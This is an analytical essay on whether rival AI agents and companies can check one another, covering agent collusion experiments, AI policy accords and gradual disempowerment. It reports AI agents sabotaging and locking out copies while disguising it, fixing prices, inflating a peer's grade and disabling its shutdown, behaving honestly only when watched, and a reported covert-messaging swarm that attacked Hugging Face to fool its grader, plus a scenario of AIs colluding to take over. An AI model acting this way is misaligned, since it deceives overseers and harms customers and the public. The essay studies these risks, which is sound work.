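A team lead improved the results, as it had for Srinivasan and colleagues. This is a problem for anyone who wants agents to restrain each other, because a lead concentrates power in one agent. But clear procedures could sometimes replace a lead. When Paliskara and colleagues gave every clinic agent firmer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what it heard, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent when they had a coordinator.

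Another problem is that agents running the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name. In another, agents playing a repeated game could all have gained by cooperating, but they all betrayed each other at the same moment.

Small differences can break this pattern. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that completed more tasks if some picked the less popular of two options. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 5.0 completed tasks to 7.25 for Gemini and from 6.0 to 7.25 for OpenAI's Sol. Giving all nine the same number made Sol's groups do worse. Claude Haiku's agents all chose the same option in every condition, so the remedy depends on the model.

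### Copies with conflicting orders

Copies of the same model can work against one another when their owners want different things, which suggests that they don't naturally act as one. Anthropic tested this by having three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every Claude model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They locked each other out and shut down each other's work, and some disguised what they were doing.

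Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful.

The experiment weakens the copying objection, since agents with identical dispositions fought when their orders differed. But the fighting was not much of a check, because the copies sabotaged each other instead of exposing faults in each other's work, and most owners would rather have no sabotage. In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide, which is what an overseer would want. But agents that can recognize a rival's aims and settle with it could also make a deal at people's expense.

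Agents from different developers interfere with one another to different degrees. When agents shared a computing budget in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with interference usually produced better results for the group, so an owner who looked only at the group's results would have no reason to object.

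### Keeping prices high

Competing sellers have an immediate reason to act against each other, because one that undercuts the rest wins their customers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI agents would undercut each other. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They were told to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, and could not communicate. Prices quickly settled above the competitive level. In their written plans, the agents expressed concern about price wars. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

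Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard model to explain when such behavior can last. Each seller charges a high price as long as the others do, and returns to the competitive price for good once anyone undercuts. Let *C* be a seller's profit per round at the high price, *D* its profit in a round when it alone undercuts, and *N* its profit under ordinary competition. If it values each round's profit at a fraction *δ* of the previous round's, it will keep the high price when

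*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

Collusion therefore requires sellers to be patient, notice undercutting and respond to it. Keppo and colleagues tested these requirements with agents running DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
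| One patient agent and a simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in aims and information weakened collusion, as did adding a fourth or fifth seller. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A mix of strong and weak agents may therefore offer customers little protection if the agents have the same aims and information.

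The agents in that study all ran DeepSeek models, apart from the simpler algorithm and some checks with an OpenAI model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) built markets of four sellers from the cheapest models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. A seller in these markets earned about 0.20 per round at the price a cartel would choose, 0.08 under competition, and 0.34 in a round when it undercut the others with a price of 1.50. By the formula above, a *δ* of only about 0.54 makes keeping to the cartel price at least as profitable as undercutting.

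When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could earn, Gemini agents 72 percent and DeepSeek agents 24 percent. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing developers did not reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and those that included Claude were less so. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT agents among the four sellers were enough to keep prices from settling, so an unreliable member can disrupt a cartel without intending to help customers.

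Lee used small models with almost no reasoning, and stronger models might behave differently. The way a company uses a model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every round. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and revised their strategy every 25 rounds moved toward competitive prices. A regulator that examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

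In Anthropic's pricing experiments, groups of three to eight agents explicitly colluded when they had a private channel, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Agents can collude in this way without being misaligned in the usual sense. Each seller's agent did what its owner wanted, at the customers' expense. Agents with different owners may therefore protect only people who have their own agent, unless someone enforces rules from outside. In an experiment that Lee describes, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but instructing the agents not to collude did not.

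### Protecting other models from shutdown

An AI auditor might also be too lenient with the model it is auditing. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models in situations where doing their job honestly would lead to another model's shutdown. In one, a model had to grade another model's answers, knowing that a low score would end the other model's use. All eight models sometimes protected the other model. They inflated its score, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its files to safety, or behaved honestly only when they believed someone was watching.

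In some conditions the rate reached 99 percent. Models protected others more when they had worked well together before, but they also protected models they knew to be uncooperative. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, said the instructions never mentioned protecting another model (Fortune, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that AI systems feel loyalty to their own kind. It repeated the experiments on five of the models and found the same tendency, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When it replaced the AI being graded with a human employee who would lose their job, the models protected the human about as often.

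Lenience toward other AI agents is less alarming than agents colluding against people, but it still makes an audit unreliable. Human auditors have the same weakness, and some of the same remedies may work. A company could use an auditor that has never worked with the model it examines, and not tell the auditor what a bad grade would lead to. These steps would probably reduce lenience but not eliminate it. Some Claude models openly refused to take part in a shutdown they considered unethical. Overseers can respond to an open refusal much more easily than to a falsified score.

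### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated to do harm that nobody had requested. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, and intended each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI for six days.

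Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to pass by fooling the program that would score them. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. When the attack began, 533 agents had already been exchanging messages for some hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined in.

The agents also made sacrifices for each other. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped their peers without any benefit to their own task, and that they did not leave the work to others. In this they were quite unlike the passive teams that Paliskara and colleagues describe. But the sacrifices were sometimes small, because agents looking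 for volunteers often approached those that had little chance of passing anyway.

The agents were only partly coordinated. A few handed out a large share of the work, while others duplicated it, got in each other's way or ignored requests to stop. Not all of them were copies of the same model. An internal research model drove most of the attack, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

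As far as anyone knows, no agent tried to stop the others or report them. Anderson offers a partial explanation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Agents were unlikely to discover the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that might have objected may never have learned what was happening. The incident is therefore a poor measure of how a typical agent would behave. It is still discouraging, because hundreds of agents could have reported the attack to OpenAI, and a single report might have ended it.

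People also missed chances to catch the agents sooner. An OpenAI team had seen some of the messaging in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about it or understand its importance. A security alert on July 19 led the company to the agents' activity, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work together on shared tasks. If so, other developers that train agents this way could have the same problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls the group a "fanatically devoted collective" and says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry. Anderson mentions one, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs at Britain's AI Security Institute.

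The incident is the most serious evidence so far for the copying objection. Most of the agents ran the same model and faced the same obstacle, so they had similar dispositions and a common interest. The incident is much weaker evidence about agents with opposing interests, such as an agent credited for catching cheats.

### A bargain between rival nations' AI

Rival governments' AI systems ought to have the most strongly opposed interests. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes how even these systems might collude. In one of its two endings, the United States and China come to depend on AI for research, strategy and weapons. Both countries' leading systems are misaligned, though they have different aims. The governments let the systems help negotiate an end to the arms race, and the systems propose that a jointly designed successor replace them both.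 Officials believe the successor will serve both countries, but it serves the two systems that designed it and eventually kills nearly everyone.

As Cotra notes, the two systems can make a deal even if they want different things, as long as both prefer it to a fight. Suppose both believe that the American system has a 60 percent chance of winning a fight, and that the fight itself would leave each of them worse off by the equivalent of 10 percent of everything at stake. The American system would then accept any share above 50 percent, and the Chinese system any share above 30 percent. Both would therefore accept a split that gives the American system between 50 and 70 percent. People get nothing in this bargain, because neither system is really negotiating for them.

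For two governments' AI systems to collude, each would need lasting aims of its own that its government would not satisfy. The two would have to recognize such aims in each other and discuss them without their governments finding out. Enough copies of each would have to go along with the plan, and together they would need enough control over weapons or infrastructure to carry it out. Each would also have to trust the other to keep the deal.

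Some collusion among AI agents has already happened on a smaller scale. Agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated for days before OpenAI understood what they were doing, and most of those that saw the attack on Hugging Face joined it. Agents from different developers have jointly kept prices high without communicating, and copies with conflicting orders have worked out truces.

There is much less evidence that AI agents have lasting aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they had a plan beyond it. Anderson warns against taking too much comfort from this, because a harmful aim that arises in one situation could spread quickly among many agents in the same situation. But an aim that depends on the situation is a weak basis for a secret plan lasting months or years. Such a plan would also require governments to give AI far more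 control over their armed forces than they have so far.

Trust may be the hardest requirement for collusion. Sellers can keep prices high together because they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish anyone who cheats. But a seizure of power happens once, and afterward the stronger system might have no reason to keep its promises. This is why the systems in *AI 2027* design a successor together. Each would still have to make sure that the other had not given the successor a secret loyalty, which today's auditors would struggle to do. Two systems far more capable than people might manage it, but nobody has shown that they could.

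### What could break up collusion

A conspirator that doubts its partner has a reason to betray it first. Suppose a system expects a share *s* of what is at stake if a plot succeeds and its partner keeps the deal, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks this will happen with probability *q*, and reporting the plot would bring a reward worth *r* to it, it will join only if

*q* × *s* > *r*.

With a 60 percent share and a 40 percent chance of success, joining is worth 24 percent of the total, so any reward for reporting that is worth more than that would be better than joining. The possibility of a reward also lowers *q*, because each system now has to consider that the other might report it. Antitrust authorities use the same method against human cartels by letting the first member to confess escape prosecution.

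Whether a reward could be large enough depends on what the system wants. A system that values a modest, certain gain, such as permission to keep running, might be easy to persuade, but one that wants as much as it can get might consider any realistic offer too small. The system also has to believe the promise. The people who control it could retrain or delete it after it told them what they wanted to know, and it could not appeal to a court. Developers would need a record of keeping such promises before they could rely on them to persuade an AI.

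The experiments so far provide little evidence about rewards for reporting collusion. In the pricing studies of Lee and of Keppo and colleagues, the agents could only set prices and had nobody to report to. Researchers could test such rewards fairly easily by giving some sellers' agents a way to inform a regulator and varying what they gain by doing so. They would also need to count false accusations, because agents could seek the reward by inventing plots.

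If the offer persuades one copy of a model, it will probably persuade most of them, and a plot that needs thousands of copies would collapse. But if it persuades none, adding more copies as watchers won't help. An operator can reduce this risk by using watchers that run a different developer's model, although such models make some of the same mistakes. Anderson recommends this for the systems that monitor agents.

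Developers could also try training agents to compete instead of cooperate, but this causes other problems. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, the model began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anderson reports that this behavior disappeared once Anthropic removed that training from a later model. Agents trained only to cooperate may defer too readily to a group, as OpenAI's did. Developers would need to train agents both to work together well on legitimate tasks and to report one another when a task stops being legitimate.

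## If no company or AI system dominates, do ordinary people keep any power?

If no company pulls far ahead of the rest, and AI agents report each other's misconduct instead of joining in, the powerful would keep one another in check. Everyone else could still be powerless, because a balance of power protects only those strong enough to be part of it.

Most people have influence because they can vote, sue, strike, and choose what to buy and where to work. *Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of this influence as AI takes over the work that people do. It could happen without any company or AI system trying to seize power.

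### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and shopping. They also influence them simply because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
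3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Those who gain wealth can use it to change the law, for instance, and then use the law to gain more wealth.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions. In the worst case they couldn't even feed themselves.

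The argument depends mainly on the second step. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what workers want because workers spend those wages. If AI did nearly all the work, people with no income besides wages would stop being customers as well as workers. Companies would sell to the owners of AI, to governments and to each other.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. Rulers also have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated country to a *rentier state*, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people's work. If workers supply 80 percent of a government's revenue, a strike by half of them threatens 40 percent of it. If workers supply only 10 percent, the same strike threatens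 5 percent, and the government can wait for it to end.

Culture depends on people in a similar way. Until recently, people wrote all the stories and arguments, and other people had to care enough to pass them on. Ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out because they lost the people who spread them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas in huge quantities, whether or not those ideas benefit anyone.

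Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks though they may live better than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. People might welcome the early stages of relative disempowerment, since goods would be cheap and medicine would improve. By the time they wanted to change course, they might have little left to bargain with.

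Government may not be able to make up for the power people lose in the economy. If it taxed automated companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and officials could threaten to cut off anyone who caused trouble. Competition also makes automation hard to stop, since the rivalry that prevents any one company or country from dominating also pushes all of them to automate.

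### Companies that serve each other

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described the economic part of this process four years earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies buy software that does most of a manager's job. Companies that automate faster make better deals, so the others have to follow. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

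For a long time, people benefit from this. Goods are cheap, which also makes it hard to bring an antitrust case, because American antitrust law focuses mostly on harm to consumers. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. In one version, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their own rules. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until people can't survive.

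Critch tells the story several times with different roles. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, and banks either fall behind or automate themselves. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives every version. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Fixing or shutting down a single AI system would therefore not be enough. He recommends making AI systems strongly averse to pushing people aside, and also reducing the pressure itself by lowering competition or finding new ways for companies to cooperate.

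However, it isn't clear in this story why shareholders would stop benefiting if each company's AI does what they want. An obedient AI could compete as hard as any other and still hand over the profits. It could also warn the board that the water was running out.

Boards might give up control a little at a time. Consulting the board takes time, so a company that lets its AI act alone gains an advantage, and the other boards feel they must do the same. Each board would prefer that everyone slowed down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind. This could plausibly lead to companies that nobody supervises properly. The argument that it would lead to extinction is much less convincing, since human owners, and any AI still working for them, would have strong reasons to negotiate over something as basic as drinking water.

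### Does people's power depend on their usefulness?

The argument holds only if AI replaces human work very broadly. Partial automation could even give some workers more power. If AI did 95 percent of the work of running a hospital but couldn't do the rest, the people doing the other 5 percent could shut it down by walking out. But most other people would not have that leverage.

Experts disagree about how soon broad replacement might come. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year difference suggests that the researchers had no firm view. AI has also advanced a great deal since they answered.

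The argument also assumes that political rights depend on economic usefulness, and the evidence for this is mixed. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Their rulers need their labor too, so being useful doesn't guarantee anyone a vote. People also don't always lose their rights when they stop being useful. Retired people vote and draw pensions in every democracy. But they have children who work, and today's workers expect to retire, so retirement is a weak test of what would happen if nobody's work mattered.

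Norway is a more encouraging case. It was a well-established democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Perhaps institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them if they are strong before the new wealth arrives. But Norway still needs its workers and their taxes, so it is only a partial test of this idea.

Voting could also become less effective, even if it remained legal. 80,000 Hours points out that elections every few years might have little influence if technology changed society much faster than that, and that lobbying and misinformation could also distort them.

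*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including one by Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out the mechanisms that would cause it. These scenarios assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is a serious weakness, because people losing their jobs can still vote and protest, and would probably do both to interrupt the process. Some resistance has already begun. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their community. Whether resistance works may depend on whether employers and governments still need people when it happens.

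Property might protect people even if their labor had no value. Suppose people own half of all capital, and automated companies that reinvest everything own the other half. All capital earns 20 percent a year, and people spend 2 percent of their wealth each year. After 50 years, people's share has fallen from 50 to about 30 percent, but they are almost 4,000 times as rich. They would be disempowered relative to the companies but not in absolute terms, and many people would gladly accept that.

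However, the calculation treats people as one owner, although a large part of humanity owns almost nothing. It also assumes that courts keep enforcing property rights against companies far more capable than the owners. Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital would not be enough to keep people in control. Owners who don't understand a business have to trust whoever runs it, and AI would run nearly all businesses.

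### An expert for everyone

AI could also give power to people who have little today. A tenant with no lawyer often faces a landlord who has one. A competent AI advocate could read the lease, find the relevant law and write a reply for a few cents. The landlord would get better help too, but going from no lawyer to a good one makes more difference than going from a good one to an excellent one. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people and can keep pace with automated institutions. 80,000 Hours adds that competition could keep giving customers smarter models, and that AI could make direct democracy easier by collecting and combining people's preferences.

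AI advocates would have to be loyal to the people they represent. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the government considers a merger between two dominant AI companies. Citizens consult their personal AI advisers, most of which run on older models from the same two companies. The advisers argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest. A person could ask a rival company's model for a second opinion, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

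Loyal advocates might still fail to protect their users as a group. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, people who each had their own agent got worse results overall than people who shared a coordinator. A million tenants, each with an advocate, could win more of their individual disputes and still have no say over housing law. To gain that say, they would need advocates that also help them organize through a union, a party or a public body.

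### Do the plans for sharing AI's wealth share control?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to gradual loss of control, in which AI becomes widespread, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Giving people money would solve this part of the problem. In October 2026, three AI companies or their leaders proposed ways to provide it. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) compares their proposals.

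| Plan | Size | Who would hold the shares | Control for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5% of the company at first | A subsidiary of Anthropic | None |
| Musk's gift | One SpaceX share for each American child | The children | Almost none |
| Altman's government stake | 5% of OpenAI | A US government fund | Some, through elected officials |

Anthropic announced its fund on October 18 in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If stockholders approve, the fund would receive 5 percent of the company's shares, and the board could add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the first 5 percent would be worth $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. The fund might donate large sums to charities or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers hurt by AI. Anthropic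 promised not to use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

The public would have no right to any of this money and no vote on how to spend it. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

Investors can own much of Anthropic without controlling it. After the company's stock market listing in November, Amazon held 14.6 percent of its stock and Google 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no vote on general matters (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote but no claim on profits. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so even somebody who bought every ordinary share on the market couldn't choose one against the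 founders' wishes. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. It may restrain the founders, but its trustees choose their own successors, so the public doesn't control it either.

Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's plan by urging the company to give shares directly to the public. On October 19 he pledged to give every American child one share of SpaceX in 2027, which he called the "first of many". He gave no details of how the distribution would work. VandeHei and Allen put the total at $10.5 billion, or roughly $145 a child. The gift would make the children owners without relying on a company or an official to spend the money well for them. But $145 doesn't replace a parent's wages, and more than 70 million people with one share each would struggle to act together.

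Sam Altman's idea is the only one of the three that might transfer some control to ordinary people. The US government would own 5 percent of OpenAI through a national investment fund, which could pay dividends to citizens as Alaska does from its oil money. Voters would have an indirect say because they elect the government. But a 5 percent owner has little influence over a company, and the government can already regulate OpenAI without owning any of it. A stake could also make regulators less independent, because strict rules might reduce the fund's profits. The idea is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress.

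Alaska's experience is also a warning that income is insecure without power. In 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans then made the dividend a leading issue in the next election for governor. They could contest the cut because politicians needed their votes.

Other proposals would give people control over AI rather than income from it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, for example, wants a citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she argues that it should represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. An assembly like this would need a way to enforce its decisions, but unlike the three wealth plans, which begin later, it would give ordinary people a say before companies deploy the technology.

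### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep control at all. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will do this, and in many cases should, once it is safe. They reasoned that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing would be irrational or even unethical.

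Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from humans. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

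Executives at other companies disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He agreed that letting AI govern was "a terrible idea", but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automation would save many lives, but that society might need to slow it to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors with too little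 supervision. Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) reported that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

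The executives' stated positions are similar, and none fully answers the worry about gradual disempowerment. Amodei's distinction works well for a self-driving car, but governing also consists of tasks. An official might let AI assess a tax return, then rank applications for housing, then draft the rules for ranking them. No single step hands over government, but after enough of them the official may only be signing what the AI has written. Altman described something similar in July 2025, saying that people might come to rely on AI systems they couldn't understand and that society could then "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without malice from anyone (The Washington Times, 2025).

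Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues in his essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) against what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that a handover will happen. In the lecture on which he based the essay, he said that people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson covered the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). That belief could help bring the handover about, since a company that considers it inevitable has little reason to give up an advantage by resisting.

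In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI companies know a handover is unpopular and a bad solution, but have nothing better to offer. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI. He discusses a more hopeful proposal by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and keeping well-behaved systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak's plan would also need a limit on how fast AI improves, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

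## What rules would have to bind the developers?

Any rule for AI developers, including a speed limit on development, needs somebody to set it and somebody to enforce it. At the White House on September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI that left setting and enforcing rules mostly to the companies.

### The White House accord

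The six signatories of the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" were Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the document.

Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in training and in use. The monitoring has to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team must confirm that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board must oversee all of this work and receive everyone's reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly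 to update their safety standards.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He also planned to appoint someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. The text leaves open turning the commitments into law later, but on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

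The voluntary accord on AI standards gives no company a role in examining another, although Trump told reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). Each company is to "partner with" an outside auditor, but the accord names none, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, so a company can pick its own. The companies' regular meetings cover future standards, not whether anyone has met the present ones. Musk's July proposal that rivals test each other's models before release was much closer to what Trump described.

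It matters a lot who picks the auditor. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any competent auditor has a 70 percent chance of finding. If a public body assigns one auditor, the company gets a clean report 30 percent of the time. If the company can quietly hire three auditors and publish only the most favorable report, it gets a clean one unless all three find the flaw. That happens about 34 percent of the time (0.7³), so the company gets a clean report about 66 percent of the time.

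In the article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might agree to leave the largest risks out of its review, or might have helped design the controls it reviews. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent checks on auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from such rules, but the gap she describes is plain from the accord's text.

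In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, paid from a common fund, and had some of their measurements rechecked by other people. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then polluted less. Auditors chosen and paid by an AI developer would have the same conflict of interest, although a model's behavior is harder to recheck than a factory's emissions.

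Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

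The accord could have some legal force even without penalties of its own, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. However, Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

The accord also relies heavily on people inside the company being heard. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An internal team that could report directly to the board might have made a difference. But boards can ignore warnings too, and under the accord the reports on a company's controls go only to the board.

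That leaves out the people whom a failure might harm. After the summer's break-ins, demands grew for developers to report incidents to someone outside the company. The federal government could build on existing rules. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the European Union requires similar reports for the most capable models. The White House has also taken steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. Reporting is cheap and reveals little that competitors could copy, but it works only if a company notices the incident. OpenAI saw some of its agents' unauthorized messages in May but didn't grasp what they meant until July.

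### Amodei's proposals

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei had called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

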